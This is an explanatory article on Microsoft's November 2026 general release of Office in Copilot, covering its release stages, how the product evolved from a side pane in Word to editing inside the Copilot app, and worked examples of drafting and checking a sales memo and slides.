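# Office in Copilot: Microsoft's November 2026 launch and its "new OS for work" pitch

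## What Microsoft launched in November 2026

Office in Copilot is a feature that puts Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside the app for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. People can create, edit and share documents, spreadsheets and slides there without opening a separate program. The full release, which Microsoft calls general availability, came on 17 November 2026, the opening day of Ignite, its flagship technical conference. Ignite ran until 20 November in San Francisco and online. It is for people who choose, run and build workplace software. Moscone Center's *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, the venue's listing, describes the audience as IT professionals, developers, business leaders and partner companies.

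Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave the keynote, and began it with an apology for the previous week's outage of Outlook and Teams. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*, reports that Nadella went on to call Copilot "the new operating system for work". (An operating system, in the usual sense, is the software that runs a computer and every other program on it, as Windows does.)

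Microsoft had already presented the product and the "new OS for work" slogan on 25 September. The change at Ignite in November was that ordinary customers could start using the Office part.

### Office, Microsoft 365 and Copilot

Office is Microsoft's family of programs for desk work, including Word for text, Excel for spreadsheets and PowerPoint for slides. Microsoft 365 is the subscription that bundles these programs with email, online storage and Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and chat. Both individuals and organisations buy it. In *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Keynote*, the technology writer Yeung (2026) puts the number of commercial seats, or paid licences for one user each, at roughly 450 million. According to Microsoft's own figures in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026), users add 90 billion emails, 15 billion Teams messages and 10 billion files every week. Even a modest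 change in where people open Word files therefore affects many workplaces.

Copilot is harder to define because Microsoft uses the name for so many products. GitHub Copilot is a separate tool for programmers. Until September, Microsoft also had one Copilot app for consumers and another for Microsoft 365 customers at work. It then merged them into a single app, officially called simply "Copilot" (Quickenden, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Home, Code and Autopilot*). The merged app now contains Office. Its AI models come from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

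The app opens on a screen called Home, where a single box takes every request. Chat answers questions in conversation, while Cowork carries out whole tasks. Cowork is an agent, meaning an AI system that acts in software, for example by searching, opening files and writing new ones, rather than only replying. In the November edition of its monthly *What's New in Microsoft Copilot*, Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a competitive analysis. The user asks once, and Cowork researches all the competitors in parallel and returns a single brief. If a request made in Chat looks too big for a conversation, Copilot may suggest handing it to Cowork, and the user decides.

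Besides Home, the app includes Code and Autopilot. Code builds working apps, such as trackers and dashboards, from a description in plain language. Autopilot is an agent for long jobs that keeps running in the background while the user is away.

### Preview, Frontier and general availability

Whether anyone can use one of these parts depends on its release stage. Microsoft uses words like "new" and "introducing" for parts at every stage.

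The earliest release stage is the private preview, a trial with a small number of customers. A public preview is open much more widely, though the software is still unfinished. Organisations can also get early access to Copilot features that Microsoft is still working on through the Frontier programme. Employees would normally have to ask their IT department whether they have access. The last stage is general availability (GA), when Microsoft regards the feature as released. Cowork had already reached GA before Ignite. In *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*, Microsoft called it the fastest-growing feature in the history of the Frontier programme.

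The feature does not reach everyone on the day it becomes "generally available". Microsoft (2026) explains in its release notes for Microsoft 365 Copilot that new features go first to a subset of users within a tenant (one organisation's own area of Microsoft 365) and later to the rest. Two colleagues can therefore have different versions of Copilot for a while.

Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026), from an independent publication that has covered Office since 1996, warns that GA does not mean all customers get a feature, because access depends heavily on their Microsoft 365 licence and Copilot rights. It adds that GA often covers one part of an announcement while other parts are still in preview. For example, the Cowork agent is in GA, but only Frontier customers got its ability to split a complex request among several models at once in November.

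### What was ready on 17 November

Jared Spataro, Microsoft's chief marketing officer for AI at Work, gave the status of most parts in a blog post on the day of the keynote. The status of some has changed since.

| Part | What it does | Status on 17 November | Status by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office in Copilot | Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside the Copilot app | Generally available | Rolled out during November |
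| Home | Starting screen that joins Chat and Cowork | Generally available | Generally available |
| Copilot Managed Runtime | Hosts and manages apps | Generally available | Generally available |
| Code | Builds apps from plain language | General availability "in the coming weeks" | Preview for Insiders in the US and Canada; general availability due in December |
| Autopilot | Agent that works in the background | Starting to reach Frontier customers | Frontier programme |
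| Copilot Workspaces | Shared spaces for a team, its agents and Copilot | On show in the keynote; needs Frontier, an extra licence or both | Several additions in Frontier, due worldwide in December |

Office in Copilot is the clearest case of a November launch, because Microsoft's update of 30 November lists it as a feature that rolled out that month. According to the update, users can fully edit real Office files inside the Copilot app, and every change carries over to the regular Office programs. Those programs continue as before, so someone who likes Word as it is can ignore the Copilot app and still open a file that a colleague made there.

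It is a little odd that Copilot Managed Runtime, the service for hosting apps securely, is on general release while Code, the tool office workers are supposed to use to make those apps, is still in preview. Constantin lists Code among the features rolling out to Frontier customers at the time of Ignite, and Office Watch expects general availability in December. On 4 December, Giret (2026) reported in *Copilot Code in Windows Copilot App is Now Available in Preview* that the preview had opened to some individual subscribers. Insiders, the volunteers who test Microsoft's software early, can now try Code in the Windows version of the app if they live in the US or Canada and have a Microsoft 365 Premium or Pro subscription.

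Nadella presented Workspaces as the answer to a gap in AI assistants, which mostly serve one person at a time, and told the audience that the "time has come for a true multiplayer form factor". Microsoft also describes Workspaces as the evolution of an existing feature, Copilot Notebooks, so Copilot already had a place for collected material. The December date in Microsoft's update applies to particular additions, which let Copilot suggest workspaces that fit what the user is doing, bring up recent changes and unresolved items, and remember a user's preferences and standing instructions between sessions. The date does not mean that every customer will have everything Nadella showed by the new year.

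Autopilot is the least finished of the six, and Microsoft has been fairly open about that. On launch day, Spataro wrote only that it was "beginning to roll out" to Frontier customers.

### Office Watch's count

Copilot was one of many subjects at Ignite. In the same keynote, Microsoft announced a platform for gathering a company's data in one place, a plugin that connects Copilot to Salesforce's sales software, and new AI models of its own. It also announced the general release of Perception, a security system whose agents attack a company's defences, detect the attacks and repair the weaknesses. Microsoft's catalogue of the news, the Book of News, has 59 entries.

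The day after the keynote, Office Watch published an attempt to work out how much of this a customer could use. Its staff went through every entry, split each one into the separate features inside it, and sorted the features by release status. The 59 entries became 215 features, which fell out like this:

- 76 generally available (35%)
- 8 live, but at extra cost
- 109 in preview or only in the Frontier programme
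- 8 still to come, with a date
- 14 still to come, without one

At least some customers could use 84 of the 215 features (39%) that week, counting both the generally available features and the paid extras. The other 131 were previews or plans.

Splitting entries into features is useful because a single entry in the Book of News can combine one finished feature with three in preview, so a count of entries would hide what Office Watch wanted to measure. But splitting takes judgement. Another reader might divide the same 59 entries into 180 features or 250, which would change the percentage. The count also gives every feature the same weight, so Office in Copilot, which changes where people edit documents, counts as much as a small setting for administrators. It relies on Microsoft's stated release status and doesn't test whether the features work. The figure is probably no more precise than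 "about a third".

Office Watch assigns 51 of the 76 finished features to Azure (Microsoft's cloud-computing business), GitHub and other platforms for developers and data specialists. The other 25 are for everyone else, including IT administrators, security teams and customers of Dynamics 365, Microsoft's software for sales and finance departments. Office Watch found that very little changed that week for people who spend the day in Word, Excel and Outlook. The two practical additions were Office in Copilot and Home, and it noted that Microsoft had announced both before.

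Office Watch mocks Microsoft's vaguer promises and advises readers to "Believe Copilot when you see it", but its account of the Copilot features agrees with Microsoft's own. Spataro's post lists the same two user-facing parts of the app as newly available, and puts Code and Autopilot at earlier stages. The two accounts differ in emphasis and in how much credit they give Microsoft for announcing the same thing twice.

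### The announcement of 25 September

Nadella promised a Copilot "super app" at Microsoft's Build developer conference in June. Spataro introduced the new Copilot in a blog post on Friday 25 September, two days after executives had shown it to corporate customers. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘A new OS for work’* that the app included Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and that Copilot could create and edit real files in them while colleagues worked on the same files.

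The slogan appeared the same day in a post by Nadella on X. In September, Microsoft said it was "building Copilot as a new OS for work". In his November keynote, Nadella called Copilot "the new operating system for work". The later wording presented Copilot as already being that system, though several of the parts announced in September were still in preview.

The trade press had covered Office in Copilot at least twice before Nadella took the stage at Ignite in San Francisco. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app*, was already using the name "Office in Copilot" on 28 September. On 12 October, Hale (2026) reported in *The new Microsoft Copilot app is getting the full Office experience* that Microsoft was putting Office inside the new app.

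Microsoft also gave a timetable in September, which Millward (2026) reported in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* for CRN, a trade publication for technology resellers. Home was to enter the Frontier programme within weeks. Autopilot would enter private preview at the end of September. Code would join Frontier at about the same time, with broad availability to follow "in the coming weeks".

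Home has done well by that standard, going from announcement to general availability in under eight weeks. Autopilot has moved up a stage, from a planned private preview to Frontier. Code has lagged behind the other two. On 17 November, Spataro wrote that it would become generally available "in the coming weeks", repeating Microsoft's September forecast word for word.

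## From Copilot inside Office to Office inside Copilot

When the first Copilot for Office launched in 2023, it opened beside a document the user already had on screen. In Office in Copilot, the user starts in a conversation and the document opens beside it. The change took Microsoft three years and involved some reversals. The company removed document editing from the Copilot app on phones, and it removed Copilot from Word, Excel and PowerPoint for some users who had only just got it.

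| Stage | Where the user started | Where the file was open | Who did the editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot pane, 2023 | Word, Excel or PowerPoint | The same program | The user, with drafts and suggestions from Copilot |
| Agent Mode, autumn 2025 | Word, Excel or PowerPoint | The same program | Copilot, over several steps, under the user's direction |
| Document agents, announced November 2025 | Copilot's chat | The regular Office program, once the agent had made the file | An agent, through the chat; then the user, by hand, in Office |
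| Office in Copilot, October and November 2026 | The Copilot app | The Copilot app, beside the conversation | The user, colleagues and Copilot, all in one file |

### A pane beside the document

Microsoft announced Copilot for Office in March 2023 and began selling it to large companies that November. Someone writing a report opened Word as usual and clicked a button to open Copilot in a side pane. Copilot could summarise the report, answer questions about it or draft a passage, which the writer then kept, changed or deleted. Copilot also had a separate chat that searched a company's emails, meetings and files. The chat answered in text, which users usually had to copy into a document themselves.

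Microsoft first tried to reduce the copying by putting more chat inside the documents. Microsoft's Patton (2025) announced in *Copilot Chat comes to the Microsoft 365 apps* on 15 September 2025 that Copilot Chat was rolling out to all users of Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and the note-taking program OneNote. Users no longer needed a paid Copilot licence to have a chat pane next to a document. Ohio State's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat Comes to All Office Apps* (2025), a notice to the university's instructors, staff and students, recommended the pane as an alternative to "switching between tools or copying content into a separate AI chat".

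A year later, Microsoft was offering Office in Copilot as a solution to much the same complaint about switching between apps. Spataro promised "no rebuilding the context in another app" in the September 2026 announcement, which Gibson printed. The advice was now to avoid the switching by staying in Copilot, whereas in 2025 people could avoid it by staying in Word.

### Agent Mode and the document agents

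At Ignite in November 2025, Microsoft promoted two features that pulled in different directions.

Before Agent Mode, Copilot had mostly offered a passage or a suggestion and left the rest to the user. Agent Mode kept the work inside the Office programs but let Copilot carry out a request in several steps, editing and formatting the open file. Microsoft (2025) called this "vibe working", after "vibe coding", which means creating software by describing it to AI. *Ignite 2025* (2025), from the Microsoft-focused news site Thurrott, reported that Agent Mode was generally available in Word but still in the Frontier programme for Excel and PowerPoint.

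A user described a document in Copilot's chat, and the Word, Excel or PowerPoint agent did the research and formatting and produced the file. The user could ask for changes over several turns, but the chat had no proper editor. As Thurrott described it, people then continued editing in the regular Office programs.

Few people had the agents at first, because they too began in the Frontier programme. Microsoft (2025) scheduled the wider release for February 2026 in a notice to administrators dated 18 November 2025 and later revised. That release covered users with a Copilot licence whose organisations had switched on Anthropic's models.

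Microsoft already treated the two routes as equals in its summary of that Ignite, telling customers they could make good Office files "whether you start in Copilot chat or in the apps". Microsoft therefore officially supported starting a document in the chat a year before Office in Copilot became generally available.

### The phone app loses its editor

On phones, Microsoft was moving editing out of Copilot. The mobile Copilot app descended from an earlier all-in-one Office app and still let people edit Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. In August 2025, Microsoft (2025) warned administrators that editing in the app would end on the iPhone and iPad. Users would be able to preview a file and ask Copilot about it, but to edit it they would have to open the separate Word, Excel or PowerPoint app, installing it first if necessary.

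The iPhone change was due to start in mid-October and the iPad change a month later. Users could still create a document through the chat and view it in the Copilot app, but had to leave the app to correct even a typo. Teams, OneDrive and Outlook on the same devices would also stop sending files to the Copilot app for editing. Microsoft (2025) planned the same change for Android phones between mid-November 2025 and mid-January 2026.

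Microsoft's message to phone users that winter was fairly plain: ask questions in Copilot and write in Word.

### Cowork and a new head of Copilot

Microsoft announced Cowork in March 2026 as part of Wave 3, a package of Copilot features. According to the technology site Neowin, Cowork used the technology behind Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Wave 3 also added Copilot features inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, so Microsoft was still building both in Copilot and in the Office apps.

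Cowork gave people a better reason to start outside Office. Spataro later suggested using it for jobs such as a customer briefing or a launch kit. A launch kit may need a document, slides and a budget, so describing the whole job and letting the agent make the files is easier than choosing which program to open first.

In the same month, Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told employees in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* that Microsoft was combining its separate consumer and business Copilot organisations. Jacob Andreou became executive vice president for Copilot, reporting to Nadella and responsible for its design, product, growth and engineering. He had led product and growth at Microsoft AI, and before that was a senior vice president at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Suleyman would concentrate on Microsoft AI's work building the company's own models.

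Ryan Roslansky, Perry Clarke and Charles Lamanna, not Andreou, took charge of the Microsoft 365 apps and the platform underneath Copilot. But in his memo, Nadella listed those apps as one of four pillars of a single "Copilot system", alongside the Copilot experience, the platform and the AI models. The new structure made Office a component of Copilot, which had been an addition to Office three years earlier.

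Nadella said the reorganisation was meant to make the boundaries between teams follow the shape of the product. Its practical effect was probably more important, because building Word into Copilot would need the people in charge of each to agree, and they now all sat on one Copilot leadership team.

### April 2026

In April, Microsoft treated paying and non-paying users differently. Those with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence or a consumer subscription got more Copilot inside Office. Thurrott's *Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Add New Agentic AI Features* reported that Copilot could now carry out multi-step edits in all three programs by default.

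In a briefing posted by South Puget Sound Community College, Microsoft (2026) told customers that from 15 April Copilot would no longer be available in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote to users without a licence. They would instead get the Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents in the Copilot app. The cutoff date was exactly seven months after Patton had announced the Copilot pane for everyone. According to Thurrott, Microsoft's plan at Ignite had been to give unlicensed users Agent Mode from March 2026.

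For this group, the order reversed in April, well before the November launch. To have Copilot make a Word file, they now had to start in the Copilot app and then finish the file in Word.

### Two Copilot apps become one

The business magazine Fortune first reported the plan for a single app in May, a month before Nadella's promise at Build. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps*, listed the expected contents as chat, the GitHub Copilot coding assistant, Cowork and a new agent with the internal name Autopilot. Word, Excel and PowerPoint were not on that list. Herrera described Andreou, the 33-year-old leading the project, as the executive Nadella was trusting to save Microsoft's AI strategy after it had fallen behind competitors.

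Microsoft began merging the consumer and business apps in the week of 13 August, starting with a small share of users. It changed the menus, the available features and how people signed in. It also added a colour to show whether someone was using a work or a personal account, since a person could now have both in one app and mixing them up could cause problems.

Consumers had to give up the most. Features including Copilot Podcasts, Group Chat and Deep Research began to go on 18 August.

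The app's name changed too. Microsoft once called its all-in-one app Office, then Microsoft 365, and from January 2025 Microsoft 365 Copilot. In August it shortened the name to Microsoft Copilot, removing the last reference to the old suite. Six weeks later, Microsoft announced that it was putting Word, Excel and PowerPoint in the app.

### The presentation in September

At the customer event on 23 September, Nadella compared AI at work to the arrival of the personal computer, when spreadsheets sent by email gradually replaced typed memos sent by fax. Two days later, as Spataro's blog post came out, Andreou gave an interview to the news agency AFP.

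*Microsoft integrates Word, Excel deeper into Copilot* (2026), an AFP report published in the Ugandan newspaper New Vision, described the purpose as making AI "the entry point" to Office. "Many people have put simplified document viewers into their products," Andreou said. "But this is full-blown Office." The remark was presumably aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both released document tools in the preceding months. The phrase "simplified document viewers" also fairly describes what Microsoft had done to its own phone app the previous autumn.

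Spataro wrote that people could use Home to ask Copilot to draft a launch brief, model a budget or build a set of slides, or to pick up a file their team was already working on. AFP reported that individual Microsoft 365 subscribers and businesses in the testing programme would get Office in Copilot first, in the following weeks.

That rollout came in October. In the announcement, Microsoft said people could start in Chat or Cowork and keep editing in the same place, or start from an existing file. The app's Library section lists a user's recent documents, spreadsheets and presentations, including those made in the regular Office programs. General availability followed at Ignite in November, where Spataro described Home as "your new starting point in Copilot".

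### A launch brief, before and after

Suppose a marketing manager has several pages of research notes and needs to turn them into a launch brief for customers.

With the 2023 Copilot, the manager opens a blank Word document, asks Copilot to draft the brief from the notes, and revises the draft there. If the manager has already discussed the notes in Copilot's separate chat, they have to copy anything useful from that discussion into Word or explain it again.

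With Office in Copilot, the manager types the request into the Copilot app. Microsoft's example begins "Turn these research notes into a customer-ready launch brief". A Word document opens next to the conversation. The manager can ask Copilot for a more direct opening or a table comparing three ways to roll out the product, rewrite a sentence by hand, and bring in a colleague. The earlier discussion stays beside the document for later requests.

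The difference is smaller for a user who already had the document agents. In spring 2026, the manager could have gotten the same brief from the Word agent in chat, and would then have opened Word to finish it.

The new arrangement therefore saves users from switching programs and repeating some of their explanations. The gain is modest for one brief, but it could add up for people who turn conversations into documents all day. A lawyer who receives a contract by email, opens it in Word and corrects two clauses gains little.

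The file is still an ordinary Word document in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, with its formatting, comments, sharing permissions and version history. The company's security rules still apply to it. The marketing manager still has to read the brief before sending it to customers.

### Word stays, and Copilot stays in Word

The separate Word, Excel and PowerPoint programs continue. Microsoft's October post explicitly allows for people moving to them from the Copilot app, which suggests the company is not about to discontinue them.

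Copilot also remains inside the Office programs. Spataro's September announcement of Office in Copilot urged anyone who hadn't tried it there lately to "take another look". Excel, for example, could now show what Copilot or a colleague had changed in a spreadsheet and why. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot September 2026 updates* (2026) reported that Copilot in Word had begun citing its sources and that PowerPoint had gained Skills, which are saved instructions for common jobs.

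Microsoft kept adding features to the Office programs after the October rollout. Its release notes of 4 November include a new Excel feature for finding the changes in a workbook, and its update at the end of that month lists more features for PowerPoint and OneNote. Licensed users can therefore work in either the Office programs or Copilot. The main exception to these additions came in April, when Microsoft removed Copilot from the Office programs for people without a licence.

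### Whether "reversal" is the right word

The Chinese technology outlet IT Home recalled in *微软Office翻开新篇章* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, that it had reported in October that Microsoft had reversed its strategy for AI in Office. Microsoft had previously mainly embedded Copilot in the Office programs, IT Home wrote, but was now putting the complete Word, Excel and PowerPoint experience into the Copilot app.

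There is a good case for the word. The first Copilot for Office could do nothing in Word without an open document. A user of the new app can start with a vague idea and let Copilot decide that it should become a document. The phone app is stronger evidence because Microsoft reversed a decision there. In October 2025 it was sending people out of the Copilot app to edit their files, and in October 2026 it was inviting them to edit files inside the app. The comparison is imperfect because the 2025 notices were about phones and tablets, and a document beside a conversation suits a larger screen.

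However, people could already create Office files from a chat before anyone used the name "Office in Copilot". The document agents were in early access in November 2025 and due to reach licensed users in February 2026. On this view, Microsoft had already changed the order of work, and the 2026 release only removed the remaining need to switch to Word. Microsoft has also kept adding Copilot features inside Office, which it presumably would have stopped doing if it had reversed its strategy.

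The second argument is right about the dates, but it understates how much work was left to do in Word. A team may spend days revising a first draft that Copilot can write in minutes. Microsoft made the same point in its October post: "Great work rarely happens in a single prompt." The 2025 agents moved first drafts into Copilot, and Office in Copilot then moved revision, which is most of the work for many documents.

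"Reversal" fairly describes the editor's move into Copilot, but it is too strong for Microsoft's overall strategy, because licensed users can still use Copilot inside the Office apps, and that option is still improving. Microsoft has added a second way into Office and is encouraging people to try it first. Figures on where people open their documents would show whether their habits have changed, but a few weeks after general availability is too early to expect much from them.

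## How a document is created and edited inside Copilot

People can describe a document on Home, reopen one from Library, or create a blank document, spreadsheet or presentation in Library and start typing, as in an ordinary editor. Library also lists AI-generated images, as well as pages, which are lighter documents that Copilot makes from its answers.

### Asking for a first draft

In its October update, Microsoft (2026) suggests using Chat for first drafts. A single memo can start there, while Cowork suits a set of files for the same meeting.

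In Microsoft's launch post, the request for a launch brief also lists the sections the user wants: an executive summary, key messages, risks and next steps. Naming the sections gives Copilot an outline and makes a missing section easy to spot. *Copilot reúne Word, Excel e PowerPoint em um superapp com IA* (Batista, 2026), in the Brazilian magazine BIT, gives two shorter examples: a budget as a spreadsheet and a presentation based on a brief.

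Until recently, Copilot users got files like these from the separate Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents. Microsoft is now retiring all three, according to Topedia Blog's *Retirement of the Word, Excel, and PowerPoint Agents in Copilot* (2026), a post by a systems engineer who follows Microsoft 365. Chat now creates and edits the files itself, and the agents should be gone by the end of December. Files made with the agents stay as they are. Users can still read their old conversations but can't continue them, so someone halfway through a report will have to start a new conversation in Chat and may have to explain the report again.

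Microsoft designed the old agents to ask clarifying questions before writing. Chat may not do this, so it's safer to include the audience, purpose and length in the first request.

### Editing by hand and by request

In the file beside the conversation, the user can make changes with familiar Office controls, or describe a change and let Copilot make it.

Copilot's multi-step edits use each program's own features, as Microsoft explained in April in *Copilot’s agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available*. Microsoft was writing about the separate Office programs, but the Copilot app also works with real Office files, so a table that Copilot adds to a document should be a real Word table that the user can widen or sort.

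Correcting one wrong name or figure by hand is quicker and safer than requesting the change. Requests are better for changes that affect the whole document, such as cutting it by half or putting the recommendations first. However, a request about style can change the meaning. If a user asks for a more direct opening, an AI model might turn "sales may recover in spring" into "sales will recover in spring", which is a promise the writer didn't make.

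### Checking and undoing changes

Edits to a spreadsheet are harder to check than edits to a memo, because changing one cell can alter results on sheets that nobody has open.

Since early November, Copilot's replies in Excel have included links to the sheets, tables, ranges and charts it has just changed. Before that, according to Microsoft's release notes, users had to work out the location from the reply and go there themselves. The links appear in the Copilot pane in Excel for Windows, Mac and the web. The release notes don't mention the Copilot app, so for an important workbook it's safer to ask for changes inside Excel.

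Users can undo a change by restoring an earlier version from the file's version history. This restores the whole file, so removing one bad edit also removes any later changes by colleagues from the current version. A user could instead ask Copilot to put the old opening back, but Copilot would be making a new edit, and the wording might not match the original. The ordinary Undo command is presumably among the familiar controls, though it isn't clear how much of a long Copilot edit it reverses at once. Users may want to copy the file before making a big request.

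### Working with other people

Colleagues can share the file, comment on it and edit it together in the same view as the conversation. They can see who else is in the document, and changes appear as people make them. Everyone works on one file, so nobody has to combine drafts.

Sharing a draft early can cause confusion, since one person may ask Copilot to rewrite a page that another is still commenting on. Teams will probably want to agree on who asks Copilot for large changes.

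Microsoft writes that teammates work "in the same view", but doesn't say in its description of teamwork whether they can read the earlier requests to Copilot shown beside the document. This matters for privacy because someone may have criticized a teammate's writing in a request before inviting that teammate. Until a team has checked, it's best to assume that everyone can see the conversation.

Microsoft promises that users won't lose context when they switch to the regular programs, but this could mean that the conversation follows them into Word or only that the document does.

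### What still needs the full programs

In a four-sentence entry in its November update, Microsoft describes "full Word, Excel, and PowerPoint editing" inside the Copilot app. The entry doesn't mention advanced features such as macros (small programs that automate work in a file), complex formulas, tracked changes or slide masters (which control the layout of every slide in a presentation).

"Full" may mean only that people can edit a file in the Copilot app, whereas the phone app had cut them back to viewing it. That seems more likely than the app having every command in the desktop programs. Moving every Excel command into another app would be a large achievement, and Microsoft would probably have said more about it.

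| Program | Described for the Copilot app | Described for the separate program | Worth testing first in the Copilot app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Drafting from notes, rewriting a passage, adding a table, comments, editing together | Tracked changes, detailed control of styles and tables | Tracked changes, long documents with many references |
| Excel | Creating a workbook such as a budget, reopening and editing an existing one | Links to the cells Copilot has changed, skills for accounting and for cleaning data | Macros, complex formulas |
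| PowerPoint | Creating a presentation from a brief, editing it, applying a company's brand through Cowork | Saved skills, including new ones for sales | Slide masters, strict company templates |

The entries in the last column are there because a mistake in any of them could be expensive and Microsoft gives no assurance about them in its November entry. They may all work well.

Of the three programs, Word probably loses the least in the Copilot app, since most memos and reports consist of text, headings and a few tables. Some of Microsoft's specialised tools also work in both Cowork and Word, including its plugin for personnel departments, which can answer questions about a document and draft from approved templates. But lawyers working on contracts rely on tracked changes to see exactly what the other side altered, so they need to know that every edit appears there, including Copilot's.

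Excel needs the most care because a finance department's main workbook may contain thousands of ten-year-old formulas and macros. Microsoft has also been adding specialised Copilot features to Excel itself. Its October update lists skills for accounting and data cleaning under Copilot in Excel, and these may not be available in the Copilot app.

For presentations, Cowork can apply a brand kit, a company's stored set of colours, fonts and preferred writing style, when the user names it in the request. This saves some restyling afterwards, but a brand kit doesn't replace a slide master. A slide can have the right colours and fonts but still have the logo where the title should be. The launch post mentions branded templates as part of the complicated work that Office in Copilot should support, but a company with strict templates should still try one in the Copilot app before its staff depend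 on it.

### Web version, file storage and offline work

Microsoft doesn't say in its November entry whether the editor is the web or desktop version of Office. Every file is in OneDrive, and several people can edit at once inside an app that isn't Word, which suggests the web version. But desktop Word also lets several people edit a OneDrive file together, so neither detail is conclusive.

Running a macro in the Copilot app is a quick way to test whether its editor is more than Excel for the web. Excel for the web can open a workbook that contains macros in VBA, Office's traditional macro language, but it can't run them, so a macro that runs would show that the editor is something more. If the macro doesn't run, the question stays open, but the user will know not to rely on the app for that workbook. It's best to use a copy of the workbook for the test.

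Keeping every file in OneDrive is convenient for people who already do so, but anyone whose files are on a laptop's hard drive or an old company server will presumably have to upload them first. The November entry names no file types beyond "real Office files", so anyone with old .xls or macro-enabled .xlsm workbooks should test those separately.

Users can't count on Office in Copilot working offline. Copilot's models run on remote servers, so a request needs an internet connection. Editing by hand could in principle work without one, but when Microsoft reduced the Android Copilot app to previews in late 2025, it moved both editing and offline access to the separate Office apps. The November entry doesn't mention bringing either back to phones. The desktop programs are still the sensible choice for offline work, provided the user has downloaded the file beforehand.

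### What users have reported so far

Office in Copilot became generally available less than three weeks ago, and independent tests of the editor are hard to find. Very little evidence therefore exists on whether it moves pictures around, breaks formulas or handles long files poorly.

The closest thing to a user's account is about the older Word agent. On 5 September, Huneycutt (2026), in *Chat-First, App-First*, advised people to draft in chat and finish in Word. Huneycutt teaches Microsoft 365 and is a Microsoft MVP, a title the company gives to outside experts. The post gives general advice without naming a trial document or counting errors. It says some people get stuck agonising over a document's structure in Word before they know what they want to say, while others get stuck trying to perfect the formatting through chat. Huneycutt considers doing the whole job in one place the most common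 mistake.

Two months later, Microsoft was selling Office in Copilot as a way to do the whole job in one place. This conflicts less than it seems with Huneycutt's advice to move to Word, which was about a chat pane without controls for tracked changes, styles and tables. The new app has an editor beside the chat. The advice is probably out of date for an everyday memo, but it still seems sound for a contract or a carefully laid-out report, at least until someone publishes a proper test with files like these.

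Microsoft (2026) also has a support page, *Limits for features in Microsoft Copilot Chat*, which it updated on 10 November. The page is worth reading before giving Copilot a long file, such as a 200-page report.

*Get started editing with Copilot in Office*, a Microsoft support page about Copilot in the Office programs, describes the results as "not only accurate but also visually polished". Companies often write this kind of thing about their own products. Users can see at a glance that a document looks polished, but checking its accuracy takes work, and they may be less inclined to do that work when the document already looks finished.

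### An illustration: a sales spreadsheet becomes a memo and slides

The company, figures and requests in this example are made up. The steps are based on features Microsoft has described, but nobody ran these requests in Copilot.

A sales manager has a workbook in OneDrive with the results for two quarters:

| Region | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | $400,000 | $460,000 | +15% |
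| South | $300,000 | $270,000 | −10% |
| West | $100,000 | $150,000 | +50% |
| Total | $800,000 | $880,000 | +10% |

The manager opens the workbook from Library, so that it appears next to Copilot, and types: "Turn these results into a two-page memo for the sales director, with a summary, a table by region, risks and next steps." Copilot creates a Word document and opens it beside the conversation. Microsoft's example starts from research notes, not a workbook, so the manager should first check that Copilot used the right sheet and both quarters.

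Total sales grew by 10%. If the memo gives average growth as 18%, Copilot has probably averaged the three regional percentages (15, −10 and 50), which gives tiny West the same weight as North. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure would badly mislead a director who wants to know how the company did.

The manager also has to check the claims built on those numbers. North added $60,000 and West only $50,000, so it would be wrong to write that "West drove the growth", even though West grew fastest. The memo may also give a reason for the fall in the South. The workbook contains only sales, so any reason has to come from somewhere else. It might well be in one of the company emails or meetings that Copilot can draw on. The manager should find that email or meeting, or take the sentence out.

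The memo also has to fit on two pages, and if the workbook is confidential, the memo should have the right security label.

After that, the manager can ask for a shorter summary, correct the sentence about West by hand and share the memo with the head of the South region for comments. It makes sense to finish these changes before making the slides, because any mistake still in the memo will end up in the slides too.

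The manager uses Cowork for the presentation because it can apply the company's brand kit. The manager asks, "Create a five-slide presentation from this memo using our brand kit." Cowork makes the slides with the company's colours and fonts. The manager then checks the numbers on the slides against the workbook, because checking them only against the memo would miss any errors already in the memo.

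Charts need a separate check. If the vertical axis starts at $750,000 instead of zero, the bar for the third quarter will be 2.6 times as tall as the bar for the second, although sales rose by only 10%. Slides also have less room than a memo, so a warning such as "the South's figures are provisional" can easily be left out. If the layout still looks wrong after a request or two, it is best to fix it in PowerPoint.

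The day before the meeting, the South reports a missing order worth $20,000. The manager corrects the workbook, which raises the South's sales to $290,000 and total sales to $900,000. Total sales are now up 12.5%, and the South's are down about 3% instead of 10%.

Microsoft's syncing keeps each file the same in the Copilot app and in the regular Office programs, but a correction in the workbook won't necessarily reach the memo and the slides, which are separate files. The manager can ask Copilot to update both, but should then recheck the totals, the regional table and the chart. The manager should also reread the text, because a memo that blames the South for a "sharp fall" would now be unfair.

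## How Copilot picks a model and finds company information

Suppose an account manager opens Home and asks what delivery date the company promised Harbour Foods, a fictional customer. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't train their models on the company's email, so no model can answer alone. Copilot has to find the messages that contain the date, leave out any the manager isn't allowed to read, and pass the rest to a model that can write a reply. Work IQ, the layer between Copilot and the company's data, finds the messages. Auto chooses the model and how much computation it uses. Copilot relies on the same two systems when someone asks for a Word document.

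### Chat, Cowork and the switch between them

Chat suits the delivery date question because the manager wants one fact. A minute later, the manager asks, "Prepare the quarterly review for Harbour Foods, with slides and a follow-up plan." Copilot has to go through three months of emails and meetings, work out what matters and make at least two files. Cowork suits this request better. Sellers already use it for such reviews, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026).

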